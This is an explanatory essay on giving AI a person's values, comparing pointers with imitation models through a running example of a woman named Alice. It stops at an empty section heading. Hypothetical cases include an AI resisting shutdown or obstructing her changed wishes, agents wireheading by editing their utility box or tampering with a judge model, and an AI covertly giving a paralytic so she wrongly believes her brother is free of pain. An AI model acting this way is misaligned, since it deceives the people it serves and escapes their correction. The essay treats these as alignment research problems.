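# Pointers and models as two ways of giving a machine a person's values

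## What is the difference between pointing at a person and modelling one?

Value specification is the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what a person values. Few people could write down their values completely, so researchers look for ways to specify them without a full list. One way is to give the system a pointer, a goal that refers to a person or her values without describing them, such as "whatever she wants". The term comes from programming, where a pointer stores the memory address of a piece of data rather than the data itself. The alternative is to give the system a model of the person, a program that reproduces how she judges and acts.

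Suppose Alice, who is forty, wants an AI to manage her affairs for the next several decades, including her savings, the family house, gifts to relatives, and medical decisions if she falls ill.

With a pointer, the AI's goal is to do what Alice values, though it may know almost nothing about her at first. It stores a reference to her and a method for estimating what she wants from evidence such as her instructions, her complaints and what she does with a free afternoon. It also needs a way to tell Alice apart from everything else in the world, and a motivation to act on what it learns.

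To model Alice, engineers record her decisions for months or years and train a program on these examples to predict or reproduce what she does, usually by a technique called imitation learning. The program's learned parameters mix her values with her habits, her half-knowledge of tax law and her impatience with forms. The engineers don't have to separate these. But the program must still decide as she would when a situation is unlike its training examples, or "out of distribution", and over forty years it will meet many such situations.

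The two designs behave differently when Alice changes her mind. At forty she would never sell the house, but at fifty-eight, after two years of nursing her brother in it, she wants to be rid of it. The AI with the pointer still has the same goal, but that goal now refers to her new wishes, so the AI puts the house on the market once it notices the change. The copy was made eighteen years ago and lacks the experience of nursing her brother. It keeps the house unless engineers retrain it on newer recordings, or unless it is such a good copy that hearing about those two years affects it as living through them affected Alice. The copy also accumulates experiences of its own, which may lead it to values she would never have adopted.

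A pointer does not fully avoid this problem, because "what Alice values" has to specify a time. If it refers to Alice as she is at each moment, the AI's goal changes whenever her values do, making the AI as inconsistent over time as she is. If it refers to Alice on the day she switched the system on, the goal stays fixed, but the AI may have reason to obstruct Alice at fifty-eight, when she wants to sell, or to stop her from shutting it down. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, treats both as compromises, since an AI cannot be fully aligned with someone who is not fully aligned with her own later self.

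### The 2025 exchange

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, compared pointers and models in a 2025 discussion of his plan to align AI by building emulations, which are models faithful enough to act in a person's place. He thinks a person's values may be about as complex as their whole mind, so evaluating those values exactly would more or less require running that mind. He supposed that a pointer to him is probably a lot simpler than a model of him. But he raised the practical consideration that the pointer would be very difficult to construct, whereas he could see how to construct the model by imitation learning. He also had a more personal reason to prefer the model. The thing that becomes powerful would then be a version of himself, and he would much prefer that to the rise of something alien that serves him from outside.

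"Simpler" refers to description length, roughly the number of bits needed to write the goal down, and whether the pointer is actually shorter is a separate question. "Difficult to construct" refers to whether anyone knows the steps. A goal can easily be short to write down even though nobody knows how to construct it. The combination of a safe, for example, is far shorter than an inventory of its contents, but that doesn't help someone who has the inventory and lacks the combination.

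A critic disputed the other half of the claim, that there is a visible route to a model. Machine-learning systems often fail when conditions differ from their training, and although many people have worked on the problem, the critic had heard of little progress in theory or practice. If that is right, the route leads to a program that resembles Alice in ordinary conditions but may do anything in a crisis. Wyeth answered that generalization in deep learning is hard but is improving quickly in practice, and that theorists understand it better than they did. As a fallback, he thinks that if the problem stays intractable, designers can make it equally intractable for the system's capabilities, so that a copy which stops resembling Alice also becomes too incompetent to do much damage. Much depends on this fallback, which Wyeth offered without a demonstration, as a belief with a research programme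 behind it.

The critic also questioned how many people share the personal reason. Some want to be powerful themselves, and a powerful copy would not comfort them. Others do not mind who or what is in charge as long as things go well. If Alice mainly wants her affairs in order, she could belong to this second group and would choose based on which design works.

Wyeth makes the case more briefly in *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* (2025). He argues that any AI aligned to a person has to represent her in enough detail to understand her values, and also has to maintain a stable pointer to that representation; in his words, "it needs to care". Imitation learning needs only the representation, because no separate system has to care about the copy. Running the copy already amounts to pursuing her values in the way she would. This depends on the copy being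 faithful, which Wyeth says is hard to achieve. Cohen and Hutter are less worried about the technique, and argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. That is a lower bar than the one Alice has set, since a poor imitation of her could leave humanity unharmed and still lose the house.

### Three jobs for a pointer

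Wyeth's phrase "very difficult to construct" leaves open which part is difficult. People use "pointer" for at least three tasks, and an AI could succeed at any one of them and fail at the others.

One job is to pick out the physical person. An AI plans with a world-model, its internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. Something in that model has to correspond to Alice rather than to her sister, whoever is logged in to her account, or the image of her face on a camera feed. People do this without effort, but a system that learns from pixels and text meets many patterns that nearly always appear with Alice, and its goal could refer to any of them.

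Another job is picking out what her concepts refer to. Theorists often idealize a person's values as a utility function, which assigns a number to each way things might turn out, higher for better. John Wentworth argues in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* that the inputs to that function are mostly latent variables, which are quantities in a person's world-model that she infers and never observes directly. For example, Alice sees her brother's face and infers that he is in pain. She wants the pain gone, and would not be satisfied if he merely looked comfortable. She may also care about the happiness of people she will never meet and whom her choices will never affect, in which case her behaviour gives no evidence about that part of her values.

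To help a person, an AI therefore has to find whatever in the world, or in its own world-model, corresponds to the variables in her world-model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, and in 2020 he considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment. Sometimes nothing corresponds. His example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This is an extreme case of ontology mismatch, where two world-models divide the world into different things, so a concept in one may have no counterpart in the other. If the AI adopts the person's world-model, it inherits her mistakes and predicts badly, but if it keeps its own, the things she values may not be defined there.

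The remaining job is to direct the AI's motivation at the target. An AI could know exactly who Alice is and exactly what she means by "pain" and be indifferent to both, just as a competent fraudster can have an excellent model of what his victim wants without caring about it. Any capable system that deals with Alice for years will probably build a detailed model of her, because predicting her is useful, so finding such a model inside an AI is weak evidence of what the AI is trying to do. Wyeth likewise distinguishes building a model of a person from using that model as a core element in making decisions. When he calls the pointer surprisingly hard to get right in the *Simple argument*, he means this job. Wentworth's difficulty is with what Alice's concepts refer to, and progress on that would not address Wyeth's worry.

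Demski calls the kind of pointer Alice would need a "compressed pointer". The AI has the abstract goal of cooperating with people while knowing very little about them, so its value function can be much simpler than theirs. Its goals are aligned with Alice's but not identical to them, and it learns the detail later. In machine-learning terms, Demski says, the question is how to specify a loss function (the score that training reduces) for learning human values.

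One objection to this is that the loss function is the wrong place to look for the pointer. The objector saw the problem as how to train a system to care about people in whatever form its own concepts allow, and the loss function need not represent that goal. Demski replied that the order of teaching matters. A system that grasps early on that its task is to learn human values can help to repair later mistakes, whereas one trained directly on particular values offers less chance of correction if the trainers chose badly, and he did not expect them to choose well. The objector granted some of this but was unsure whether "do right by humans, whatever humans turn out to be" is any easier to instil than something plainer, such as wanting people to have plenty of resources and the freedom to use them. They disagreed about how readily a system can be motivated by something that abstract, and neither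 had evidence that settles it.

### Maximizing the box and maximizing the function

Even a perfect specification of Alice's values can be built into a machine incorrectly. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it: Alice has a brother, while "Alice" has five letters. Demski applies this distinction to goals. Suppose engineers have Alice's utility function and put it in a software module, the box, which takes a description of a possible future and returns a score. They could build an agent that maximizes "the function in the box", meaning whatever function the box turns out to contain, or one that maximizes the particular function they put there.

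The quotation marks can change which action the agent chooses when its actions can alter the box. Let U be the function the box contains today, U_a the function it would contain after the agent takes action a, and w_a the world that would result. The agent that mentions the function chooses the action with the highest U_a(w_a), while the agent that uses it chooses the action with the highest U(w_a). If no available action alters the box, U_a and U are the same function and the two agents behave identically.

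Suppose the agent finds a way to edit the box. Paying Alice's bills leads to a world that scores 60 under U. Rewriting the box so that it returns 100 for everything, and leaving the bills unpaid, leads to a world that scores 5 under U. The agent that mentions the function values tampering at 100 and paying the bills at 60, so it tampers. This is wireheading, which means satisfying a goal by interfering with whatever measures or defines it. The agent that uses the function compares 5 with 60 and pays the bills. It needs no rule or penalty against tampering, because the unedited box gives tampering a low score. Daniel Dewey proposed this second design and called it an observation-utility maximizer.

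A related ambiguity arises when an agent has to learn its goal from signals. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* analyses an idealized agent of this sort and finds that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". If someone sends a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that the reward being sent was itself the satisfactory thing, and no later observation can refute this conclusion.

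Dewey's repair works because the engineers in the story had a function to put in the box. Alice's engineers have no such function, only Alice herself, whose values are in her head. An AI could flatter her, mislead her or gradually wear her down until she became easy to satisfy. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading and compares the task to dereferencing a pointer, which in programming means following an address to fetch what is stored there. He saw no obvious counterpart to Dewey's repair that would remove the difficulty.

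### Three uses for a model

A model of Alice also raises different problems depending on its role in the larger system. Wyeth has in mind a model that acts. It reads the letters, moves the money and decides about the house, and the system has no motivation apart from the model's. If the model is faithful, it makes roughly the decisions Alice would have made with more time.

Engineers could instead make the copy a judge. A separate planner generates ten thousand ways of arranging Alice's estate, the copy scores a two-page summary of each, and the planner carries out the winner. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target when it is optimized hard. The winner may therefore be the plan whose summary reads best, and its drawbacks may lie in whatever the two pages leave out. A perfect copy would not help, since Alice would fall for the same summary. A copy that acts directly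 runs less of this risk, because it thinks up a handful of plans in Alice's usual way instead of searching through thousands for the one most likely to impress her. Using the copy as a judge also brings back the problem of motivation, because the planner has to aim for the copy's honest verdict. A planner built to obtain high scores could get them by tampering with the copy.

Engineers can also extract values from the model. They would try to separate what Alice wants from what she believes and the ways in which she is irrational, then give the wants to a better planner. But the same behaviour can be split in many ways. If Alice never opens letters about her pension, she may not care about it, or she may care so much that she is afraid to look. Stuart Armstrong has argued that preferring simpler explanations does not solve this problem, and that a learner could even end up with her values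 reversed. A copy that acts as Alice does would not need to choose between the explanations, but it would also leave the letters unopened, which may not be what she wants from an AI.

When Wentworth set out the pointers problem, he made an exception for imitation. "Pure human-mimicking AI", he wrote, has a mostly unrelated set of problems, which stem largely from the shortcomings of humans, especially in groups. He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that a faithful copy of Alice thinks with Alice's concepts. It worries about her brother's pain using the same latent variable she does, with the same mistakes, so nobody has to say what that variable corresponds to in another world-model. The exception seems to hold only when the copy itself acts. If engineers extract Alice's wants and pass them to a planner with a different world-model, someone has to translate them. A planner that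 submits its plans to the copy also has to describe them in terms the copy understands.

The two approaches can also be combined. One suggestion in the 2025 discussion was to let an AI learn its world-model as usual, from observations of an environment with people in it, and then extract the part that models the person. That part would draw on everything the AI has learned about psychology and neuroscience. It would also stay current, so if Alice turned against the house, the model would reflect the change. But the engineers would first need a pointer to find Alice inside a world-model that may not divide the world as they do. Wyeth thought this technically harder than pure imitation, but allowed that something like it might become necessary once an imitation starts to operate in the world and has to check with the original person how it should generalize.

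## Is a pointer shorter than a model?

Wyeth guesses that a pointer to him is simpler than a model of him, meaning that it has a shorter description. Kolmogorov complexity defines description length exactly, with K_L(x) as the number of bits in the shortest program in the language L that prints x and then stops.

The lengths of a pointer and a model depend on the language they are written in. Mark Xu illustrates this in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* with an imaginary version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A thousand-letter program would then take ten thousand letters. But Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so a programmer can type exec in forty letters, put the ordinary program after it in quotes, and add about fifty characters instead of nine thousand. Something similar works for any two general-purpose languages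 L and M. Once someone writes an interpreter for M in L, K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c, where K_L(x) is the length of the shortest program in L that outputs x, and c is roughly the length of the interpreter and is the same for every x.

The length of a description can depend heavily on the language it is written in. A designer could give a language a one-letter command that prints a complete model of Alice, and in that language no pointer would be shorter than the model. Comparing lengths only makes sense in a language that nobody designed with Alice in mind, and even then a difference smaller than the length of a typical interpreter means little.

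### Counting the bits

Suppose the pointer is a set of coordinates in space and time. The observable universe has a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres and a human body takes up about 0.07, so Alice could be in any of some 5 × 10^81 body-sized places. Choosing one of them takes 271 bits. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, and choosing one second takes another 59 bits. The coordinates take roughly 330 bits in total, about as much as forty characters of text.

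Her brain can serve as the model. It has around 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. A synapse with 16 to 32 distinguishable strengths stores 4 to 5 bits, and measurements in rats fall in that range. The total is about 5 × 10^14 bits, or about 60 terabytes, more than a trillion times the length of the address.

However, the 330 bits identify Alice only for a reader who already has a description of the universe, a coordinate system with an agreed origin, and a rule for getting from whatever is at the address to what it values. The description of the universe might be short if physics is simple and deterministic. If physics involves chance, its laws alone do not determine that Alice exists, so the description must also specify the outcomes of a great many chance events, or which of the possible histories to look in. The address can be shorter if the reader starts with more information.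 For example, someone who has a numbered register of the eight billion people now alive can point to Alice in 33 bits.

An AI needs a world-model to be of any use, so it is reasonable to leave the length of that model out of the count. The relevant quantity is the conditional description length K(x | w), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the world-model w as input. But the world-model does not include the rule for reading off a person's values, and nobody knows how long that rule is. It could be a short instruction to ask Alice, or it could require a theory of how behaviour reveals wants. Engineers would only have to write it once, though, since the same rule should also work for her brother.

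The figure for the brain is probably too high. Many synapses do overlapping work, and Alice could lose many of them without becoming a different person. Others store things that have little to do with her values, such as how to ride a bicycle or the floor plan of her old school. People share much of the remaining structure. The human genome, which directs the building of a brain, holds only about 6 billion bits, so engineers who already had a good model of people in general might need to add little to get Alice. A program can also reproduce her judgements without reproducing her synapses. Nobody knows how much all this would reduce the figure, but even if it cut it by a factor of a million, the model would still be more than a million times as long as the address.

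This comparison measures the pointer's length with the world already given, but the model's length without it. If the world is given in both cases, "go to this address and copy the brain there" is a complete description of Alice's brain, and it is only slightly longer than the pointer. In symbols, K(brain | world) ≤ K(address | world) + c. So in the strict sense of description length, the two are close. The large difference is between a description that someone can run and one that someone must first look up, like a library call number, which can be far shorter than the book only because the library keeps the book.

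### Values that mention oneself

Just before comparing the two options, Wyeth said that a fairly simple term dominates some people's values. His example was the very hardcore preference utilitarian, who wants everyone's preferences satisfied. But even such people care a little extra about themselves and those close to them, and Wyeth thinks including this self-reference makes a description of their values drastically more complex.

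Wyeth was answering a proposal for an AI with preferences over all mathematical structures, of which our universe might be one. That setting has no coordinates, so "me" can only mean "whatever fits the following description", and the description may have to contain most of a mind. If Alice wants her brother in particular to be well, it has to contain most of his mind too. Inside a single world that the AI already represents, "me" and "my brother" need only two addresses. Wyeth's remark therefore holds for a description that has to stand alone, and it is also a good reason to expect the pointer to be shorter than the model.

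But "drastically" applies best to Wyeth's utilitarian. If most people's values are as complex as he believes, a description of Alice's values already contains her mind and can refer back to it in a few bits. Favouring someone also takes less information than reproducing their mind. An AI that sends Alice's brother a monthly allowance has to tell him apart from other people, but it doesn't need to know his opinions. It needs a full description of his mind only if Alice cares about that particular mind surviving, including which future copies would count as him.

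### Christiano's definitions

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, tried to write a precise definition that would specify a person's values without listing them. His *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) describes what goes wrong when such definitions rely on the simplest program that fits. Four months later, he published such a definition anyway, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure that determines its values instead of the values themselves.

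The definition starts with Alice in a sealed room, where engineers record everything that reaches her and everything she does in response, such as what appears on a screen and what she types. These inputs and outputs are the only data that identify her, and the definition does not mention neurons. It then takes what Christiano's later summary, *What is paul-boxing?*, calls "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior".

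Infinitely many programs fit the record but give different answers to inputs that Alice never received, so the definition ranks them by simplicity. One standard method, known as the Solomonoff prior or the universal prior, gives a program p of length |p| the weight 2^(−|p|), so a program ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. For a new input x, the probability that Alice would answer y is the total weight of the programs that fit the record and answer x with y, divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the record. A cruder method uses only the simplest program that fits the record.

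The definition then places the model of Alice in a hypothetical environment where she can reflect with powerful computers and as much time as she needs, and it adopts whatever values she finally settles on. Christiano calls this part "explicit" extrapolation because it works out what a person would conclude by following her through the process. Nobody has to carry out the process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. An AI with weak hardware could accept the goal at once and reason about what Alice would probably conclude, much as people can. As an early commenter pointed out, it could also decide that it needs an exact answer and turn every available planet into computers to get one. Another reader worried that a village fool would fail at the task, and that nobody knows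 how much more capable than the fool a person must be to succeed.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that decisions about what to include in the model are themselves value judgements. Hunger makes people less charitable, so perhaps the model should leave it out, but the capacity to go hungry may also be part of why people feel for others. This objection is strong against a brain model that engineers build by hand, but it has less force against Christiano's definition, in which the record and the ranking by simplicity determine whether the model gets hungry. Somebody still has to choose the person, the hypothetical environment and the length of the reflection, and the objection applies in full to those choices.

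Christiano thinks the fragility of minds makes it easier to identify Alice from the recording. A slightly wrong copy of her brain could behave very differently from the original, and if small errors produce bad predictions, a modest amount of observation is enough to rule the wrong copies out. That seems right for errors that show up in the recording. It does not help with a program that matches every recorded keystroke for some reason other than being a correct copy, and his 2011 essay was about such programs.

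### When the shortest program is not a model of the person

If Alice types at fifty words a minute, eight hours a day, for a year, she produces about 50 million characters, or 400 million bits. The shortest program that fits this record can't be much longer than the record, since a program can store all of it. That is too short to store the 5 × 10^14 bits that describe her synapses. Either the program is a much coarser model than her brain, or it computes the synapses by working out the history of the universe from its laws and using an address to find her in it. Adding brain scans would lengthen the record without making the universe any harder to describe.

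The second possibility is the first hazard Christiano describes. If a deterministic universe has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour is essentially that description, not a description of the person alone. This becomes a problem when the definition calls for a response to a new input. A program that replays history does not need the recorded inputs, because the simulated history already contains them. If it is given a question nobody ever asked Alice, it may ignore the question and print whatever she actually typed next.

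In Christiano's other hazards, somebody else is behind the answers. An agent with far greater resources might simulate the experiment, and could then control what the simplest program predicts. Xu works this argument out in detail, largely from Christiano's later writing. He lists four kinds of program that would predict what a person types:

- one that simulates her and her immediate surroundings;
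- one that simulates the whole Earth and picks her out;
- one that simulates the universe from its beginning and picks her out;
- one that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours and report what she types.

The Solomonoff prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time. The third program may therefore be shorter than the first two, because the early universe was simpler than the Earth is now, although picking out one person's typing still takes a lot of code. The fourth could be shorter still if the other universe is simpler than ours. It plays the same role as exec in the imaginary Python, an indirect method that gives the shortest program.

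Xu estimates the detour's length in bytes. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule and can form elaborate patterns. The rule takes between 6 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that eventually gives rise to intelligent life, and 2 for a procedure that reads output from some cell. With the 6-byte version of the rule, the total is about 16 bytes, though he treats anything from 10 to 1,000 as reasonable. Alice's address alone takes 41 bytes. The inhabitants of the other universe would not need that address in their program, because they could look for her themselves.

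The simulated beings would also have to find everyone else they wanted to influence, and spreading their predictions over many targets would give each prediction less weight. Xu answers that they can be selective. Perhaps one universe in a million or a billion uses a version of the prior in which theirs is simple, and perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest saves them 30 to 40 bits. A definition that fixes the goal of a powerful AI would be one of their main targets. They would predict Alice's typing correctly for as long as anyone could check, and then predict that she types a request that suits them. A program with this plan written into it would be longer than one that always predicted her correctly, but this program doesn't need to contain the plan because the simulated beings think of it themselves.

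All these numbers are guesses, and Xu says he is no expert on how large the starting pattern must be. One critic also objected to the reasoning, arguing that the inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot observe which of their actions the program reads out, or whether a given action comes out as a 1 or a 0. They would have to guess, and a wrong guess would end their influence. Christiano had expected them to work out the simplest ways of reading data from their universe and use those. The critic replied that the program is least likely to read from the simplest places, because a much shorter program could produce the same output without the inhabitants.

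Another difficulty is that no program can compute the universal prior exactly. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* infers that the simulated beings could not use the prior or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could plan around it. A reply points out that understanding a method well enough to influence it often takes much less power than running it. This answers the objection in principle but does not show that the simulated beings would understand the prior well enough to influence it.

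Nobody can test any of this directly, but it does show that "the simplest program that fits" is an unsafe way to refer to a person. This holds even if alien interference is unlikely, because the replay problem arises without aliens. Penalizing long running times would count against programs that simulate universes. However, Christiano concluded in 2011 that such changes may solve one problem or another but do not readily solve all of them.

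He did not regard the 2012 definition as an adequate solution either. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. In *What is paul-boxing?* he says that other approaches have mostly superseded the box, and that it was never really necessary. He also says there that instead of specifying values through a definition of a human mind, people should use such weak descriptions to give an indirect instruction, like "do whatever it is that people want", and have the AI ask them when the time comes. He thinks these indirect targets are much less fragile.

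### Asking what she would have answered

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, addresses the replay problem by explicitly including the change of input in its definition. She offered it as an alternative to PreDCA, an earlier scheme that uses mathematics to identify the user and the user's utility function. Leake found it hard to predict whether that mathematics would pick out the right part of the user's mind.

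To apply QACI to Alice, engineers first give her a large file, the question, and she later produces another file, the answer. The time between the two is the interval. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes a "carver", a function that separates a piece of data from the rest of a world and provides a way to put different data in its place. The formal goal uses a carver to find the question file in a mathematical description of the world and replace its contents with a new question. It then runs the world forward from that point and reads the new answer from the original answer's location. The result is what Alice would have written if the file had contained the new question.

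One answer would hardly be enough to settle what an AI should do with the future. But Alice can use her answer to request another interval, with her notes so far as the new question, and the next Alice can do the same. In principle this gives her centuries of reflection, none of which takes place in the actual world. At the end she provides a utility function, which the AI pursues. Unlike the model in Christiano's box, the Alice in each interval has her body, desk and telephone, because the definition never separates her from her surroundings.

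The file works as an address without a coordinate system. A gigabyte of random data contains 8 billion bits, so the chance that the same data occurs somewhere else by accident is negligible. But if the goal has to contain the whole file, the pointer is about 24 million times as long as the 330-bit address, though still some 60,000 times shorter than the description of Alice's synapses.

Deliberate copies are a problem, however. The file may also exist on a backup disk, in the computer's memory and on a server in another country. Changing the backup wouldn't change what Alice reads, so the definition has to find the copy she reads. *the qaci alignment plan table of contents*, the project's index, lists this separately as the "blob location problem". The definition also has to settle what counts as finding the data "in the same way" in another world. According to the rough sketch, a carver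 would return garbage in the great majority of other worlds, and the hope is that the cases in which it works will add up to a signal stronger than the noise. But the garbage may not be random. A carver could be complicated enough to supply part of the answer itself, in which case the answer would no longer be Alice's.

QACI also depends on a simplicity-weighted guess about which world the files are in, so the argument about simulators applies to it. One commenter objected that QACI does not scale, and that everyone will already be dead by the time an AI is powerful enough to implement it. The objection is fair about the order of events, since somebody would have to build a system that pursues a formal goal before a less careful developer built a powerful one that doesn't.

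In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson wrote out the mathematics of the proposal at Orthogonal, the organisation behind QACI, and believed they had filled in most of the critical details. QACI has no known implementation, and no one has shown that the formula would return Alice's answers if someone could evaluate it.

### Why a short definition can be hard to find

In *Indirect decision theory*, the writer doubts that their own utility function has a simple specification, and admits they don't know what that specification is even if one exists. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output, because it is impossible to tell whether some candidates will ever finish running. Trying every candidate is hopeless too, since there are about 2 × 10^99 strings of 330 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

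This hardly matters for Alice's address, since engineers can walk up to her. But they don't know the rule that leads from Alice to what she values, and they have no test for whether a proposed rule is right. Someone guessing the combination of a safe knows a guess is right when the door opens. A goal that refers to Alice's values and one that refers to her signature on a form may lead to the same actions for years, so watching the machine may not reveal which goal it has.

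Imitation learning has an easier search, even though its target is much longer. Each recorded decision shows how far off the program's prediction was, and training adjusts millions or billions of parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers can produce a very long description of Alice this way without knowing what any of the parameters should be. For the short description, they have no comparable measure of whether the latest attempt is closer than the last. Wyeth's trade-off therefore still holds when the lengths are compared, provided that the pointer can use an existing world-model and that the rule for reading off values turns out to be reasonably short.

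## How can a machine pick out a person and what the person cares about?

Coordinates can locate Alice at one moment, but an AI that manages her affairs has to keep track of her for forty years. In that time she will move house, turn grey and replace most of the atoms in her body. The AI also has to identify the things she cares about, and some of those, such as her brother's pain, are not objects with clear boundaries.

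### Following one flower

John Wentworth's essay *Pointing to a Flower* (2020) poses the tracking problem for a simpler organism. In a simulation of a garden that follows every molecule, a user draws a boundary around one flower at the start. A programmer must then write code that lists the particles inside that flower at any later time. If the flower has died and rotted away, the code may return an error. Otherwise, its list should match what a person would call "this flower".

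The obvious rules fail, and most of them would fail for Alice in the same way:

- "The same molecules" fails because a living flower replaces most of its molecules.
- "Whatever is inside the original boundary" loses the flower as soon as it moves.
- "Whatever looks like the original" loses the flower when it blooms or wilts, and may switch to a similar one nearby. Alice at eighty may look more like her mother than like herself at forty.
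- "An instance of a pattern that recurs in the data" needs other instances, and there may be no other flowers.
- "The dense region continuous with the original" works in air, but not if someone dunks the flower in a bucket of water.
- "The cells with this DNA" would confuse Alice with an identical twin. It also loses a flower that a biologist has enlarged by expansion microscopy, which bursts the cells but preserves their arrangement.

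Wentworth's own rule depends on how much information gets out of an object. Let X be the variables inside a candidate boundary and Y the variables far away. Noise in the air, light and soil between them wipes out most of the detail in X, so a summary, f(X), can hold all the information X carries about Y. This means that Y is independent of X given f(X). For a flower, the summary includes its outline, its colour and how it deflects the breeze, but not the position of each cell.

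Suppose a gardener moves the flower but the boundary stays where it was. The flower then counts as "far away". Its cells have kept roughly the same arrangement, so their old positions predict their new ones, and the summary has to include all the old positions. If the boundary moves with the flower, those details stay inside and the summary is short. The rule therefore selects a boundary through space and time for which the summary, f(X), contains less information than it would for slightly different boundaries. A boundary that wove around individual particles might make the summary even shorter, so Wentworth adds the complexity of the boundary to the score.

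This handles the bucket, because water wipes out detail at least as well as air does, and the enlarged flower, because its structure survives. One reader asked how the program could know that the user meant the flower and not a petal. Wentworth replied that a petal has its own minimal boundary, and the outline drawn at the start determines which of the two is meant. A particular cubic metre of air has no such boundary, so there is no natural way to say where it is five minutes later.

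In 2020 the rule was an outline without a working program. Wentworth proposed trying it on a wave, which takes much less computation to simulate than a flower and also moves, changes shape and consists of different particles from one moment to the next.

The rule looks promising for Alice's body, but copies of her could make its answer ambiguous. Suppose engineers scan her brain in detail and store the scan on a server. If the boundary encloses only her body, the summary has to contain all the information the server holds about the fine structure of her brain. A boundary that also enclosed the server could leave most of that information out. The rule might therefore give two answers about where Alice is, and an AI that looks after her would need to know which one she meant.

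Another reader thought that people identify objects by recurring patterns, and that words such as "emotion", "grammar" and "cold" refer to things with no consistent low-level structure for the rule to follow. Wentworth agreed about those words. Much of what Alice cares about is like this, so even a perfect tracker of physical objects would miss much of it.

### What her values take as input

*The Pointers Problem* treats the person as an ideal decision-maker, so none of the difficulty comes from human irrationality. Her world-model is a causal diagram, in which each variable depends on the variables that cause it. She picks the action a with the highest value of E[u(X) | do(a)], where X stands for all the variables in her model, u is her utility function, E is the average over what she thinks might happen, and do(a) means she takes the action herself. A few of the variables are observations,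 such as the light that reaches her eyes. Nearly all the others are latent, meaning she doesn't observe them directly. Trees, cars, atoms and other people are all latent variables.

Alice's utility depends on the latent variables themselves, not on her estimates of them. Suppose her brother is in hospital, in pain, and she can choose one of two drugs for him. A painkiller stops his pain with probability 0.7, and he looks calm only if it works. A paralytic stops his pain with probability 0.1 but makes him look calm with probability 0.99. If freedom from pain is worth 1 and pain is worth 0, the painkiller has an expected utility of 0.7 and the paralytic 0.1, so Alice would choose the painkiller.

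Now suppose an AI chooses the drug without telling her, and its goal is to make her as confident as possible that he is free of pain. She puts the probability that he is free of pain at 0.9 when he looks calm and 0.1 when he grimaces. With the painkiller, her average confidence will be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. With the paralytic, it will be 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, so the AI gives him the paralytic.

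The AI in this example has the wrong goal, but an AI can make the same mistake while trying to learn what someone wants. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one of these worlds, there is a genocide in a country that gets little attention. He doesn't notice it and ranks that world as high as the others. When a picture does include mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, he ranks it low, and the AI may conclude that he prefers genocides that stay out of the news.

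Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work if they had unlimited computing power and accurate world-models. But real people can't foresee most of what an action will lead to. Some actions don't fit into their world-models at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into anyone's world-model a thousand years ago.

Watching what Alice does is not enough to learn what she cares about either, even if she is perfectly rational. Suppose her utility is u = B + kS, where B is her brother's happiness, S is the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, and k is how much she cares about the stranger. If nothing she does affects the stranger, kS is the same for every action and cancels out whenever she compares two of them. She makes the same choices whether k is 5, 0 or −5. She never needs to work out S or even think about the stranger, which is how someone with a finite mind can have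 values about a whole world.

The AI can't ignore k so easily, because it may be able to send money to Mumbai or influence the price of medicine there, and its best action would then depend on k. Alice's behaviour therefore leaves her values most uncertain where the AI has powers she lacks.

### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts may look harmless, because if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy, and an AI could drop that part of the utility function. One commenter argued that most of a person's values don't involve ghosts, so someone who stops believing in them will still want to protect her family. People who light incense for ghosts may also do it because their neighbours do, or because they like incense.

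Demski makes the example harder by supposing that nearly everyone Alice knows tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and that the ghosts are central to her reasons for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives. A good enough model of Alice could predict how she would change if she learned that there were no ghosts, but she might not trust that change. If the news left her bewildered, she would eventually find something else to believe, and she has no reason now to think it would be good. An AI that adopted her predicted reaction would treat her confusion as her considered view. Demski thinks she needs philosophical help to decide how to react.

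His own example of ontology mismatch, depression, involves no false belief about the supernatural. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that produces a set of symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another, such as poor sleep and low mood. A model of five symptoms that reinforce one another may need ten links, one for each pair. A model with a hidden cause needs only five, one for each symptom, so it is easier to think with.

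But the hidden cause is an additional fact that could in principle vary independently of the symptoms. Alice can wonder whether her brother is still depressed after all five symptoms have gone. That question has no answer in a model that contains only the symptoms and their links.

Suppose the AI has a more detailed model than Alice does, and she asks it to cure her brother's depression. It may know better than any doctor which links to break, but nothing in its model corresponds to "depression". It could aim to convince Alice that he is cured, which repeats the mistake with the paralytic. It could also use her model instead, but then it would treat him less well than its own model allows.

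### Translating her concepts

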